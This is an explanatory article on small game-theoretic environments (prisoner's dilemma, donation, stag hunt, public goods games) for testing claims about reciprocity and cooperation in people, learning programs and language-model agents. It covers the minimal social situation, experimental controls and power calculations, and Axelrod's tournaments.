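# Minimal multi-agent environments for testing claims about cooperation and moral behaviour

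## What is a minimal multi-agent environment?

A minimal multi-agent environment is a small game or simulated world in which two or more agents affect one another's results. It includes only the features named in the hypothesis being tested and whatever else is needed for the test to be able to show that the hypothesis is false. Economists, biologists, psychologists and computer scientists use these environments to test claims about cooperation, reciprocity and moral behaviour. The agents may be people, strategies in an evolving population, programs that learn by trial and error, or large language models.

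In *2 × 2 games played once*, Guyer and Rapoport defended studying such small games by comparing them to physics, where the basic laws describe ideal objects moving through frictionless space. A simple model lets the researcher vary a few things and keep the rest constant. They also held that two players with two choices each are enough for social interaction. That may be true of interaction in general, but testing a particular claim often requires more, and a setting just large enough to test one claim can be useless for testing another.

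### The standard games

Most minimal environments start from a social dilemma, a situation in which each player has some reason to act selfishly even though all would do better if all cooperated. Choices are labelled by their payoffs rather than their moral worth, with "cooperate" for the choice that serves the group and "defect" for the choice that serves oneself.

In the prisoner's dilemma two players choose at the same moment, without talking. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), in *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, used these points, with player 1's score first:

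| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Game theorists label the four payoffs with letters. T is the temptation to defect on a cooperator (4), R the reward for mutual cooperation (3), P the punishment for mutual defection (2) and S the "sucker's payoff" for cooperating alone (1). Any game with T > R > P > S is a prisoner's dilemma. With these payoffs, a player earns one more point by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the other player does, so defection strictly dominates cooperation.

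A Nash equilibrium is an outcome in which no player could do better by changing only their own choice. A Pareto optimum is an outcome from which no change could help one player without hurting another. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium and the only one of the four outcomes that is not a Pareto optimum.

Players may meet once (one-shot play) or many times (repeated play). The game began in the repeated form. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry, Flood and Dresher persuaded two colleagues to play it a hundred times in succession in early 1950, and Albert Tucker later added the story about prison sentences for an audience of psychologists. Repetition lets a player respond to what the partner did before. Repeated play also needs a further condition, 2R > T + S. Over two rounds, players who take turns exploiting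 each other earn T + S each, while steady cooperators earn 2R each (5 and 6 in the table). If the inequality were reversed, taking turns would earn both players more than steady cooperation, and "cooperate" would be a misleading label.

The ending also needs care, because players who know they are in the last round have no future cooperation to protect. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of language models in social dilemmas, uses the standard remedy, in which a weighted coin flip after every round determines whether there will be another.

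Three relatives of the prisoner's dilemma are common in this field. In the donation game, a player who cooperates loses c and the other player gains b, with b larger than c. In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. In the volunteer's dilemma, which Tennant and colleagues treat as the game of Chicken, everyone suffers unless somebody makes a sacrifice. The table gives one player's payoff, using numbers from Tennant and colleagues, and the last column lists the Nash equilibria in which nobody randomises.

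| Game | Both cooperate (R) | Cooperate alone (S) | Defect alone (T) | Both defect (P) | Nash equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 | both defect |
| Donation game | b − c | −c | b | 0 | both defect |
| Stag hunt | 5 | 1 | 4 | 2 | both cooperate; both defect |
| Volunteer's dilemma | 4 | 2 | 5 | 1 | exactly one cooperates |

The games differ in why a player would defect. Tennant and colleagues distinguish two motives, greed and fear. Greed is the extra payoff from defecting on a cooperator, and fear is the loss from cooperating with a defector. The stag hunt contains only fear, the volunteer's dilemma only greed, and the prisoner's dilemma both. A researcher with a hypothesis about trust therefore has a reason to pick the stag hunt, because a player who trusts the partner to cooperate gains nothing by defecting.

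The donation game is a prisoner's dilemma in which defecting saves exactly c, whatever the partner does. The prisoner's dilemma above is a donation game with b = 2 and c = 1, with two points added to each player's payoff.

With more than two players the usual choice is the public goods game. Each of n players holds an amount e and contributes some part of it, x. The experimenter multiplies the total by m and divides it equally, whoever contributed. Player i receives

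e − xᵢ + (m/n)(x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ).

A contributed unit brings its owner back only m/n, but adds m to what the group receives. When m lies between 1 and n, each player does best by keeping everything and the group does best when all give everything. Tewolde and colleagues use three players with one unit each and m = 1.5:

| Other players who contribute | Payoff for contributing | Payoff for keeping |
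|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

### Minimal for which hypothesis?

A repeated prisoner's dilemma with two players who remember only the previous round is enough to test the hypothesis that agents practise direct reciprocity, meaning that they treat a partner as that partner treated them. The learning programs of Tennant and colleagues observe only the pair of moves from the previous round. There are four possible pairs, so a policy (an agent's rule for choosing an action in each situation it can observe) is a list of four actions, and without randomising there are only sixteen such lists. Some of them reciprocate. Others always cooperate or always defect, and the hypothesis can fail because agents can end up with those.

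The same setting is too small for indirect reciprocity, in which agents treat someone according to how that person is known to have treated others. With two players, each player's reputation consists only of how they have treated the other, and adding rounds doesn't change this.

A test of reputation must therefore add players and a way for information about their behaviour to spread. In the model of *Indirect Reciprocity under Incomplete Observation*, a donor and a recipient play the donation game while a third player watches and marks the donor as good or bad. The same two players never meet again, which rules out direct reciprocity as an explanation for any cooperation that appears. *Transient nature of cooperation by pay-it-forward reciprocity* describes a version with human players in chains of 17 or 19. Each player learned what the next person in the chain had done for the person after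 them, then chose whether to keep a sum of money or pass it on, doubled, to that next person.

*The co-evolution of direct, indirect and generalized reciprocity* (2024) expresses the difference as a single number, λ, which is the probability that a player revises an opinion of someone after that person has dealt with a third party. If players never let their experience with one partner affect their opinion of another, then at λ = 0 they rely on direct reciprocity alone, and at λ = 1 they take account of every interaction, whoever was involved. With only two players, λ has no effect because there are no third parties.

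How much memory the agents should have also depends on the claim. One remembered move is enough to test whether agents reciprocate at all, but testing whether a longer memory helps or harms cooperation requires comparing different lengths. *The Memory Curse* (2026) therefore varied the visible history between 0 and 80 rounds for groups of two or three language-model agents.

The choice of partners can also make a setting too small. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) discusses groups made up entirely of copies of one language model. In such a group, an agent that adjusts to the stakes may produce the same pattern of play as one that follows a fixed rule, so a researcher has to vary the environment to tell them apart.

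### Who plays, and in what kind of world

Researchers work with three kinds of artificial agent. The first kind belongs to an evolving population, in which each agent follows a rule of behaviour without needing to reason, and rules that earn more become more common. *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* describes the standard strategies in reputation models: always cooperate, always defect, help only those in good standing, or help only those in bad standing.

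Learning agents are programs that adjust their policy to increase a numerical reward. The agents in Tennant and colleagues' work estimate how much each action is worth in each situation, correct the estimate after every round, and play 10,000 rounds. Language-model agents read a description of the situation and answer with an action. Tewolde and colleagues note that researchers have to build earlier kinds of agent for one set of rules, which makes it hard to say what "the same" agent would be under different rules. A language model can play any game that fits in a text description.

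The worlds vary as much as the players, and the simplest is a payoff table. A network of players is more complex. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) placed language-model agents on the networks from an earlier experiment with people, where each node is one player in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Gridworlds are more complex again. They are simple maps on which cooperating takes a series of actions. Simulated societies go further, with many agents, many possible actions and a long history. A gridworld may still be minimal if the hypothesis concerns something that a payoff table cannot represent.

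### A worked example: the minimal social situation

In 1956 the psychologists Sidowski, Wyckoff and Tabory set out to explain social interaction through reward and punishment, without appeal to awareness or understanding. Siegel (1976), in *Development of Cooperation Between Children in the Minimal Social Situation*, quotes the three features they thought essential: people can reward or punish one another, their rewards and punishments come mainly from others, and they can learn the relevant responses by trial and error.

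Two students sat apart, each with two buttons, a points counter and electrodes on one hand. One button gave the other student a point and the other button gave that student a shock. Neither student knew that there was anybody else. With 1 for a reward and 0 for a punishment, the payoffs are:

| | Player 2 rewards (C) | Player 2 punishes (D) |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 rewards (C)** | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |
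| **Player 1 punishes (D)** | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |

Thibaut and Kelley later named this game mutual fate control. A player's choice does not affect that player's own score, so all four outcomes are weak Nash equilibria. Players also have no temptation to defect, so strictly speaking the game is not a social dilemma. It isolates the question of whether two people can come to help each other without meaning to.

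Thibaut and Kelley suggested in 1959 that the players could do this by following a rule now known as win-stay, lose-shift, in which a player repeats a choice that brought a reward and changes one that brought a punishment. If both players follow the rule, there are only four combinations of first choices to check.

| Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|
| C, C | C, C | C, C |
| D, D | C, C | C, C |
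| C, D | D, D | C, C |
| D, C | D, D | C, C |

Every start leads to mutual reward within two further rounds, and the players then stay there. If C is 0, D is 1, and 1 + 1 counts as 0, each player's next move is the sum of both players' previous moves, because a player changes move exactly when the partner has just played 1. After one round, both players therefore play the same number. In the next round, each plays that number added to itself, which is 0, so both play C.

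The same arithmetic applies to larger groups, as Coleman, Colman and Thomas showed in 1990. The players sit in a ring, and each player's button affects only the next person. Four players always reach full cooperation within four further rounds, and groups of 8, 16 or any higher power of two always get there eventually. Three players usually fail. Full cooperation can only follow a round in which everyone made the same choice, and a round in which everyone punishes can only follow one in which C and D alternated around the ring, which is impossible with an odd number of players. Three players therefore succeed only if they all happen to start with the same choice, which has a one in four chance. Few theories of social behaviour make a prediction as specific, or as odd, as that four strangers will cooperate more reliably than three.

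If the players take turns instead of choosing simultaneously, any start except two rewards leads to an endless cycle of one reward and two punishments. Siegel reports that Kelley and colleagues tested this in 1962 and found that uninformed pairs did better when they chose simultaneously.

In early experiments with pairs, typically about 75 per cent of choices were cooperative after 200 rounds. But Mitropoulos (2000), in *Learning under minimal information*, doubted that the first participants had been unaware of each other, since they could press whenever they liked and see the response at once. Most of the studies also rewarded participants only with points.

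*Learning to Cooperate Without Awareness in Multiplayer Minimal Social Situations* (Colman, Pulford and colleagues, 2010) reported a cleaner test. Eighty-five students at networked computers pressed one of two keys 200 times, and after each press received five pence or nothing. Random delays hid the link between the machines, and afterwards no participant showed any sign of having guessed it. The ten pairs cooperated in 57 per cent of choices over the first fifty rounds and 67 per cent over the last fifty. This increase narrowly missed significance in a conventional analysis of variance, but a time-series analysis found a steady rise. Groups of three, four and six showed no learning. The groups of four stayed at about 50 per cent, although they would have been certain to succeed under the strict rule.

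Colman and colleagues then simulated players who follow the rule with errors. In the best-fitting simulation, players broke the rule 20 per cent of the time after a reward and 50 per cent after no reward, and both rates halved every 200 rounds. Cooperation rose from 54 to 67 per cent in the simulated pairs and hardly changed in the quartets. Errors do more damage in a larger group because cooperation takes longer to recover. At the starting error rates, a pair in which one player has made an error recovers without another about one time in ten, while a quartet does so about four times in ten thousand.

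The noisy rule fits much better than the strict one, but it is also a much weaker claim. Its error rate starts at 50 per cent, so at first a player who has just lost is as likely to stay as to shift. Colman and colleagues also chose the error rates to match the data. The same rates fit another experiment moderately well, in which players knew that their computers were linked. Two further experiments, with only 50 rounds, needed errors that faded eight times as fast.

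Mitropoulos had already found that the averages can mislead. He told 17 pairs that they were playing a two-person game, but not what the payoffs were, and paid them over 100 rounds. The overall rate of cooperation rose from roughly 54 to 66 per cent, but this did not reflect gradual learning within pairs. Seven pairs settled on mutual reward, five of them by the ninth round, and the other ten never did. In those ten, players repeated a successful choice 63 per cent of the time and changed an unsuccessful one only 42 per cent of the time. Leaving out the successful pairs biases these figures against the rule, but the low rate of changing is still hard to reconcile with any version of "lose-shift".

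Knowing more about the game did not reliably help players. In experiments by Colman and colleagues, pairs who knew their payoffs were linked did no better than pairs who did not, and higher stakes did not help groups of three or four. When groups could talk every ten rounds and then learned that their payoffs were linked, two of the five trios seemed to suddenly see the solution and cooperated perfectly in the last ten rounds. Mitropoulos (2001), in *An Experiment on the Value of Structural Information*, found that a small hint about the payoff structure significantly improved coordination.

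Siegel's own experiment, with 19 pairs of young schoolchildren, distinguishes what win-stay, lose-shift produces mathematically from whether people follow it. Ten pairs learned to cooperate unaided, yet the children followed the rule only about half the time at first and not significantly more often later. Siegel then explained the rule to five pairs, and four began to cooperate immediately.

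## How is a claim about cooperation turned into a small experiment?

A researcher testing a claim such as "this agent reciprocates" needs a game, a set of partners and a measurement that could prove the claim wrong. The steps below all use one illustrative example, with invented figures, in which a language-model agent plays a donation game with one partner for thirty rounds. The claim is that the agent practises direct reciprocity.

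### Stating the claim and naming its rivals

The claim "this agent reciprocates" is too vague to test, because a sympathetic reader could find some reciprocity in almost any record of play. A testable version specifies the size of the effect: the agent cooperates at least 20 percentage points more often after its partner cooperates than after its partner defects, and the partner's action causes the difference.

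The word "because" commits the claim to one explanation, but rival rules of behaviour could produce similar play. The agent might be kind to everyone. It might copy the last move it saw, whoever made it, which is a serious possibility for a program that works by continuing a text. Less obviously, it might repeat its own last move. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, had five commercial models play a repeated prisoner's dilemma against copies of themselves. In all five, the model's own previous move predicted its next one more strongly than the partner's did.

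The average score cannot distinguish these rules. In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) criticise earlier work on language models for relying on average scores, since very different strategies can earn the same total. Suppose a partner cooperates at random half the time, with b = 2 and c = 1. An agent that cooperates 90 per cent of the time after cooperation and 20 per cent after defection cooperates in 55 per cent of rounds and earns 0.5 × 2 − 0.55 × 1 = 0.45 points per round. An agent that ignores its partner and cooperates at random 55 per cent of the time earns the same.

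### Choosing the payoffs

The payoffs should create situations in which rival explanations predict different actions. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* does this with a game in which six players start with 40 units each and put 0, 2 or 4 of them into a shared pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool ends below 120, a catastrophe destroys everyone's remaining units with probability p. A player who contributes when p is high may be responding to the danger or may contribute by default. When p is 0, contributing helps nobody, so only the second explanation predicts it. Four of the five models tested still contributed when p was 0.

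In the reciprocity example, the donation game removes a different ambiguity. With the common prisoner's dilemma payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, defecting gains a player two points against a cooperator but only one against a defector. An agent that expects its partner to play the same move again therefore has more to gain from defecting after the partner cooperates than after the partner defects, which could hide real reciprocity. In the donation game, the immediate gain from defecting is always c, the amount a player gives up to cooperate, whatever the agent expects its partner to do.

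### What the agent knows and whom it meets

The agent in the example sees its own and its partner's earlier moves, but no reputation scores, because those would introduce indirect reciprocity. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) tests a claim about reputation, so it takes the opposite precaution. It trains agents to discriminate between partners, then repeats the test with direct reciprocity disabled. Payoffs and discrimination stayed about the same, so both must have depended on reputation.

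The researcher also has to decide whether the agent knows when the game will end. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) told models they would play ten rounds. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine and never in round ten, when the partner could no longer respond. Announcing the ending is therefore useful for testing whether an agent repays kindness when it has nothing further to gain.

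An experimenter testing the broader claim that an agent reciprocates at all can hide when the game will end, which keeps this last-round effect out of the data. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) used thirty-round games and told the model only that another round was likely. But hiding the end may affect models less than people. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) describes earlier work in which GPT-4 did not respond to changes in the probability of another round, although this probability strongly affects human cooperation.

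Changing partners every round removes the usual reason for direct reciprocity, so comparing fixed with shuffled partners can test whether cooperation depends on it. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), people cooperated in 56.1 per cent of decisions with fixed partners and 28.5 per cent with shuffled ones. One model, Qwen, cooperated in every round of both conditions, while another, Phi, cooperated 28 per cent of the time with fixed partners and 50 per cent with shuffled ones. A high cooperation rate with a fixed partner is therefore weak evidence that having a fixed partner causes the cooperation.

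If the players can talk, an agent may cooperate because of a promise instead of a past move, so the example allows no messages. Researchers who want to study talk need a silent version for comparison. In *Playing Against the Machine*, 234 people played against either a chatbot or another person, and some games against the chatbot allowed no communication, to provide this comparison. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) makes the same kind of comparison for gossip. Its players never meet the same partner twice. After a donor decides whether to donate, the recipient publishes an assessment of the donor in one version and does nothing in the other.

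An agent can fail a test of reciprocity simply because it misunderstands the rules. *Nicer Than Humans* (2024) found that prompt comprehension strongly affected how the weaker language models of that time played. The researcher can check comprehension by asking the agent what payoffs each pair of moves gives. These questions should go in separate calls whose answers never enter the game, as *Cooperation Without Adaptation* did, because they may otherwise change how the agent plays.

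### The reciprocity index

The measure in the example is the reciprocity index, which Affonso calculated for 25 language models:

index = P(cooperate | partner cooperated) − P(cooperate | partner defected).

The index is the probability that the agent cooperates if its partner cooperated in the previous round, minus the probability that it cooperates if its partner defected. An agent that cooperates with probability 0.9 after cooperation and 0.2 after defection has an index of 0.7. An unconditional cooperator has an index of 1 − 1 = 0. An unconditional defector also has an index of 0, so the researcher should report both probabilities as well as their difference.

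The models Affonso tested covered most of this range. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8 per cent of the time after cooperation and 4.5 per cent after defection, an index of 0.88. GPT-5 Nano's rates were 2.1 and 1.0 per cent, an index of about 0.01. Llama 3.3 70B cooperated more often after defection (22.2 per cent) than after cooperation (14.3 per cent), so its index is negative.

The same index can mean different things against different partners. Researchers often use scripted opponents, which follow a fixed rule, so they know exactly what the agent was responding to. The four standard rules are always cooperate, always defect, cooperate at random half the time, and tit for tat, which starts by cooperating and then repeats the other player's last move. The table shows what four invented agents would do against them in the long run.

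| Agent | Cooperation with "always cooperate" | With "always defect" | With random | With tit for tat | Index with random | Index with tit for tat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 | cannot be calculated |
| Cooperates at random, 55% | 55% | 55% | 55% | 55% | 0 | 0 |
| Repeats its own last move 90% of the time | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.64 |
| Cooperates 90% after cooperation, 20% after defection | 90% | 20% | 55% | 67% | 0.7 | 0.7 |

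The third agent ignores its partner's moves, yet against tit for tat it appears to reciprocate. Tit for tat's last move is the agent's own move from two rounds ago. The agent repeats its previous move with probability 0.9, so the chance that it makes the same move as two rounds ago, by repeating twice or switching twice, is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. It therefore cooperates 82 per cent of the time after the partner cooperates and 18 per cent after the partner defects. The random opponent's moves do not depend on the agent's, so play against that opponent should provide the main measurement.

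The other opponents are still useful. An agent that meets only unconditional cooperators never has to respond to a defection, but comparing its play against "always cooperate" with its play against "always defect" shows how far it adjusts to a consistent partner. Tit for tat is the only one of the four that rewards cooperation, so it can reveal an agent that reciprocates only when it benefits from doing so. Scripted opponents also let researchers calculate the best possible play. In a game with three options per round, *Cooperation Without Adaptation* enumerated all 59,049 ten-move sequences a player could make alongside five scripted partners.

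When the partner responds to the agent's moves, the analysis must account for the agent's own last move. Jung and colleagues look only at what the agent does after rounds in which it cooperated, and measure how much less it cooperates if the partner defected in that round. Han and colleagues estimate the effects of the two players' previous moves separately. They warn against the common shortcut of subtracting the cooperation rate after the agent alone defected from the rate after the agent alone cooperated. This difference equals the effect of the agent's own move minus the effect of the partner's, so an agent that tends to repeat its own moves can seem to punish cooperation even if it reciprocates. Affonso's index pools rounds from ten different games and from all opponents, including responsive ones. This probably cannot explain an index of 0.88, but it makes small index values hard to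 interpret.

### Controls for copying and for labels

An agent that copies the last move it saw has the same index as a true reciprocator, even against a random partner. To tell them apart, the researcher can add a line to the prompt below the partner's last move. This line shows the last move of a stranger in an unrelated game, which neither helped nor harmed the agent. The computer draws both moves at random, and the researcher calculates an index for each. A reciprocator responds to the partner's move and ignores the stranger's, while a copier repeats the stranger's move because it comes last. The researcher reverses the order of the two lines in half the runs, in case the agent copies whichever move comes first.

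Only shuffling partners would be a weaker control, because the last move the agent saw would come from someone who had actually helped or harmed it. An agent that passes kindness on to its next partner would then look like one that copies the last move it saw.

The second control changes the labels. The actions should have neutral names, such as the letters F and J used in *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023), since a word like "cooperate" may influence the choice. But an agent could also prefer one letter to the other. If it picks J 90 per cent of the time and J means cooperate, it seems very kind. Swapping the letters in half the runs exposes this preference, because cooperation falls to 10 per cent in those runs. Affonso drew one of six pairs of letters at random for each game and also randomised the order of the options.

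Swapping the letters for both players does not expose an agent that copies letters, because the copied letter still means the same thing. For that, the researcher has to cross them, so that J is the cooperative choice for the agent and F is the cooperative choice for the partner. With the same invented probabilities as before, the two controls give these indices:

| Rule | Response to partner, with stranger's move shown last | Response to stranger | Response to partner, letters crossed |
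|---|---|---|---|
| Kind to everyone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reciprocates | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Copies the last letter shown | 0 | 0.7 | −0.7 |

Real results will be less tidy, so the researcher has to decide in advance how to interpret them. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026), which trains pairs of agents to exchange messages, set such a rule for one of its controls. The effect counted as present if, among other conditions, it was at least half as large as in the main experiment. It counted as absent if it was no more than a fifth as large and did not consistently exceed the effect in a further control. The reciprocity example could use the same fractions. If the response to the stranger is at most a fifth of the response to the partner, the researcher rejects copying as an explanation. If it is at least half, copying remains possible. A result between the two leaves the question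 undecided.

### Changing one feature at a time

Each control changes one thing, so that the researcher knows what caused any difference. This is hard because one change can bring others with it. In *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026) tested whether conversation changes language-model agents. They gave eight copies of one model short private briefings and let them talk in pairs for 30 rounds. Before and after, the copies answered a ten-item personality questionnaire unrelated to the conversation. Across five personality traits, their answers shifted by a total of about 0.9 points more (about 0.18 per trait) than those of copies with the same briefings and no conversation.

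But a conversation also makes each agent write a lot of text. Zheng and colleagues therefore added a condition in which each agent wrote the same number of passages alone. Solitary writing produced about three quarters of the shift, which would otherwise have looked like an effect of social interaction. The remainder, about 0.2 points, was too small to distinguish from chance with eight runs in one condition and five in the other.

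### How many runs?

The experimenter must next choose what counts as one observation. A thirty-round game contains thirty decisions, but later decisions can depend on earlier ones. If an agent stops cooperating for good after one early defection, its remaining decisions all result from that event, and counting them separately would treat one accident as more than twenty pieces of evidence. The independent unit is therefore the run, meaning one complete game from a fresh start. Agents that interact are not independent of one another either, and Zheng and colleagues treat each group of eight as a single observation.

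Treating related observations as independent can change a conclusion. In pilot data for *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026), three language models reviewed the same pieces of code. An analysis that treated all the reviews as independent gave an apparently significant result (p = 0.044). When the researchers accounted for several reviews being of the same piece of code, p rose to 0.19.

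To plan the number of runs, the researcher chooses the smallest difference worth detecting. In the example this is an index of 0.2, such as 70 per cent cooperation after the partner cooperates and 50 per cent after the partner defects. The usual standard is 80 per cent power, meaning an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference if it exists, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm if it does not. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) gives the general formula, in which the required sample grows with the variance and shrinks with the square of the difference. For two proportions p₁ and p₂ it becomes

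n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5 per cent risk and the 80 per cent power. With 0.7 and 0.5, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.25) / 0.04, or about 90. If each run supplies one scored decision, the researcher needs about 90 independent runs in which the partner has just cooperated and 90 in which the partner has just defected. A researcher who treated rounds as independent would wrongly conclude that three or four thirty-round games were enough for each condition.

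Using more decisions from each run helps, but by less than their number suggests. If m decisions in a run have an average pairwise correlation of r, they carry as much information about the cooperation rate as m / (1 + (m − 1)r) independent decisions. For example, thirty decisions with r = 0.3 are equivalent to about three independent ones. Researchers usually do not know r before a pilot study, so 90 runs per condition is a cautious plan.

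Extra runs of one model cannot show what other models do. As *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) explains, repeated answers from a single model are not independent in the way that answers from different people are. Ninety runs of one model can support the claim that it reciprocates under a particular prompt, but they are a sample of one for the claim that language models reciprocate. A study that covers many models may run each one only a few times. Affonso ran the nine frontier models only once against each scripted opponent in each game, and acknowledges that this limits the precision of the individual estimates.

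Because runs cost little, researchers are also tempted to keep trying prompts and measures until one shows an effect. With twenty independent tests and no real effect, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5 per cent level is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, therefore asks researchers to decide on the unit of analysis, when to stop and how to handle multiple tests before they collect data. The plan should also cover replies that the program cannot read. When Han and colleagues got an unreadable answer, they asked again up to two more times and then recorded a defection, so any error from this rule could only lower the measured cooperation rate.

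### Seeds and parameter sweeps

Runs differ partly by chance. A random seed is the number that starts a program's sequence of random draws, and reusing it reproduces the same draws. For learning agents, the seed affects all of training, so a researcher has to train the agents again with several seeds, because playing one trained agent many times measures only how that agent plays. In the reciprocity example, the seed determines the random partner's moves, so using the same list of seeds in every condition gives the agent the same sequences of moves to respond to.

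Fixing the random seed does not always make a language model's answers repeatable. *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026), a study of agents in a social-deduction game, used a model that can answer the same prompt differently even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness. The researchers therefore replayed each situation unchanged to measure how much the answers varied on their own. If a model always gave the same answers, however, 90 runs with the same prompt and partner moves would provide no more information than one.

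A parameter sweep repeats the experiment over a range of values for a setting the researcher had to choose, such as the payoffs, the length of the game or the size of the group. In theory, multiplying every payoff by the same positive number changes only the units. Han and colleagues tested this with ten multipliers from 0.01 to 1,000. Grok 4.20's cooperation rate ranged from 27 to 91 per cent depending only on the multiplier, while Claude Haiku 4.5's stayed between 37 and 45 per cent. A researcher who tried only one payoff table could have concluded that Grok was selfish or very cooperative, depending on the table.

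The example needs at least two sweeps. One multiplies b and c by the same number, which should leave the index unchanged if the agent responds only to the incentives. The other changes the ratio of b to c, which is how much the recipient gains relative to what the donor gives up. The index may reasonably change in this second sweep, which shows the range of ratios over which the claim holds. Five ratios at three scales make fifteen payoff tables, and 180 runs of each make 2,700 games, before any controls. Running that many games is practical with a language model but rarely with people.

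The sweep should also vary the starting conditions. Phelps (2016), in *An Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Dynamics of Cooperation in Small Groups*, criticises an earlier simulation of reciprocity because its population always began with equal shares of every strategy, so it did not show whether cooperation would emerge from other mixtures. In the reciprocity example, the scripted partner should open with defection in half the runs, since an agent that never forgives may look friendly as long as nobody defects first.

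Averaging across models can hide the effect of the parameter being varied. Han and colleagues tested five models at ten multipliers. Grok's cooperation rate varied by 64 percentage points across the multipliers, but the pooled rate varied by only 15 because the models' rates changed in different directions.

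## What have the simplest games shown about reciprocity?

The best-known tests of reciprocity are two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. A very simple reciprocal rule won both. Later researchers changed his assumptions one at a time, adding new opponents, occasional mistakes, evolving populations or partners who never meet again. Most of these changes overturned the previous conclusion about which rule does best.

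### Axelrod's tournaments

*Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980) reports a tournament in which 14 entrants, mainly experts in game theory, each submitted a program to play the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Every program played 200 rounds against each of the others, against a copy of itself and against an extra program that chose at random. The payoffs were T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, so two programs that always cooperated with each other would score 600 each, and two that always defected would score 200 each. The program with the most points across all its matches won.

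Tit for tat, the simplest entry, won. It copies the partner's last move, and it averaged 504 points per match, compared with 500 for the runner-up. Axelrod called a program "nice" if it was never the first to defect. The eight nice programs took the first eight places, with averages from 472 to 504, and the best of the others averaged 401.

Axelrod then published the results and invited entries for a second tournament. According to his report, *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1980), the 62 entrants could all learn from the first tournament, but this time they did not know how long each match would last. Tit for tat won again, and Axelrod credited its success to being nice, retaliatory, forgiving and clear.

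Only part of the original code survives. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the 63 programs running again and repeated the second tournament 25,000 times. Tit for tat won 63 per cent of the repetitions. A program by Otto Borufsen, which usually behaves like tit for tat but is designed to escape from cycles of retaliation, won 31 per cent. Axelrod's published result was therefore the most likely one, but another program might well have won with different random numbers.

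The opponents affected the first tournament's ranking more than chance did. *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) reanalysed the scores. The nice programs scored almost the same against one another, so their order depended largely on two other entries, which Axelrod called "kingmakers". Tit for tat scored 597 against each of them, while the nice program in sixth place scored only 319 and 200. When Rapoport and colleagues matched the eight nice programs only against one another, the sixth-placed program won and tit for tat tied for last.

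They also divided the 15 programs into three groups of five, with the group winners meeting in a final. Across all 756,756 possible divisions, tit for tat won 11 per cent of the finals and the original runner-up won 30 per cent. When the programs were ranked by matches won instead of points, tit for tat came last, because it can never outscore its partner. This last criticism is less persuasive, since a player in a prisoner's dilemma has no reason to care about beating its partner, and the program with the most match wins averaged only 328 points.

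The programs in the second tournament were also unusually cooperative. Knight and colleagues found that they cooperated in 75 per cent of moves, probably because many entrants had designed theirs to cooperate with tit for tat. Tit for tat was still the most frequent winner with up to four newer programs added. But when they added 209, the best of Axelrod's original entries was Borufsen's, in 16th place, and most of the leaders were rules that researchers had trained by computer. *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma* reports that tit for tat won none of 50,000 repetitions of a tournament with 176 strategies.

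### When reciprocity withstands defection

A tournament ranks programs only relative to the other entrants. But one can calculate exactly when it is worth cooperating with a partner that plays tit for tat.

In the donation game, cooperating costs you c now. A tit-for-tat partner repays you with b in the next round, if there is one. If w is the probability of another round, each act of cooperation is worth wb − c on average, whatever you do in the other rounds. You therefore do best by always cooperating if wb is larger than c, and by always defecting if it is smaller. Reciprocity withstands defection when

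w ≥ c/b.

Comparing total payoffs gives the same condition. *Scaling the phase-planes of social dilemma strengths shows game-class changes* sets out the general case for repeated games, in which two players who always cooperate each earn the reward for mutual cooperation in every round, over an expected 1/(1 − w) rounds. In the donation game, each player's expected total is (b − c)/(1 − w). A player who always defects against tit for tat gets b in the first round and nothing afterwards. Cooperation yields at least as much when (b − c)/(1 − w) ≥ b, which rearranges to w ≥ c/b.

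With b = 3 and c = 1, the probability of another round must be at least one third, so an expected length of 1.5 rounds is enough. The table's last column gives the share of a large population that must play tit-for-tat for those players to earn as much as unconditional defectors.

| Probability of another round (w) | Expected rounds | Tit for tat against tit for tat | Always defect against tit for tat | Share of tit for tat needed |
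|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 1.33 | 2.67 | 3 | no share is enough |
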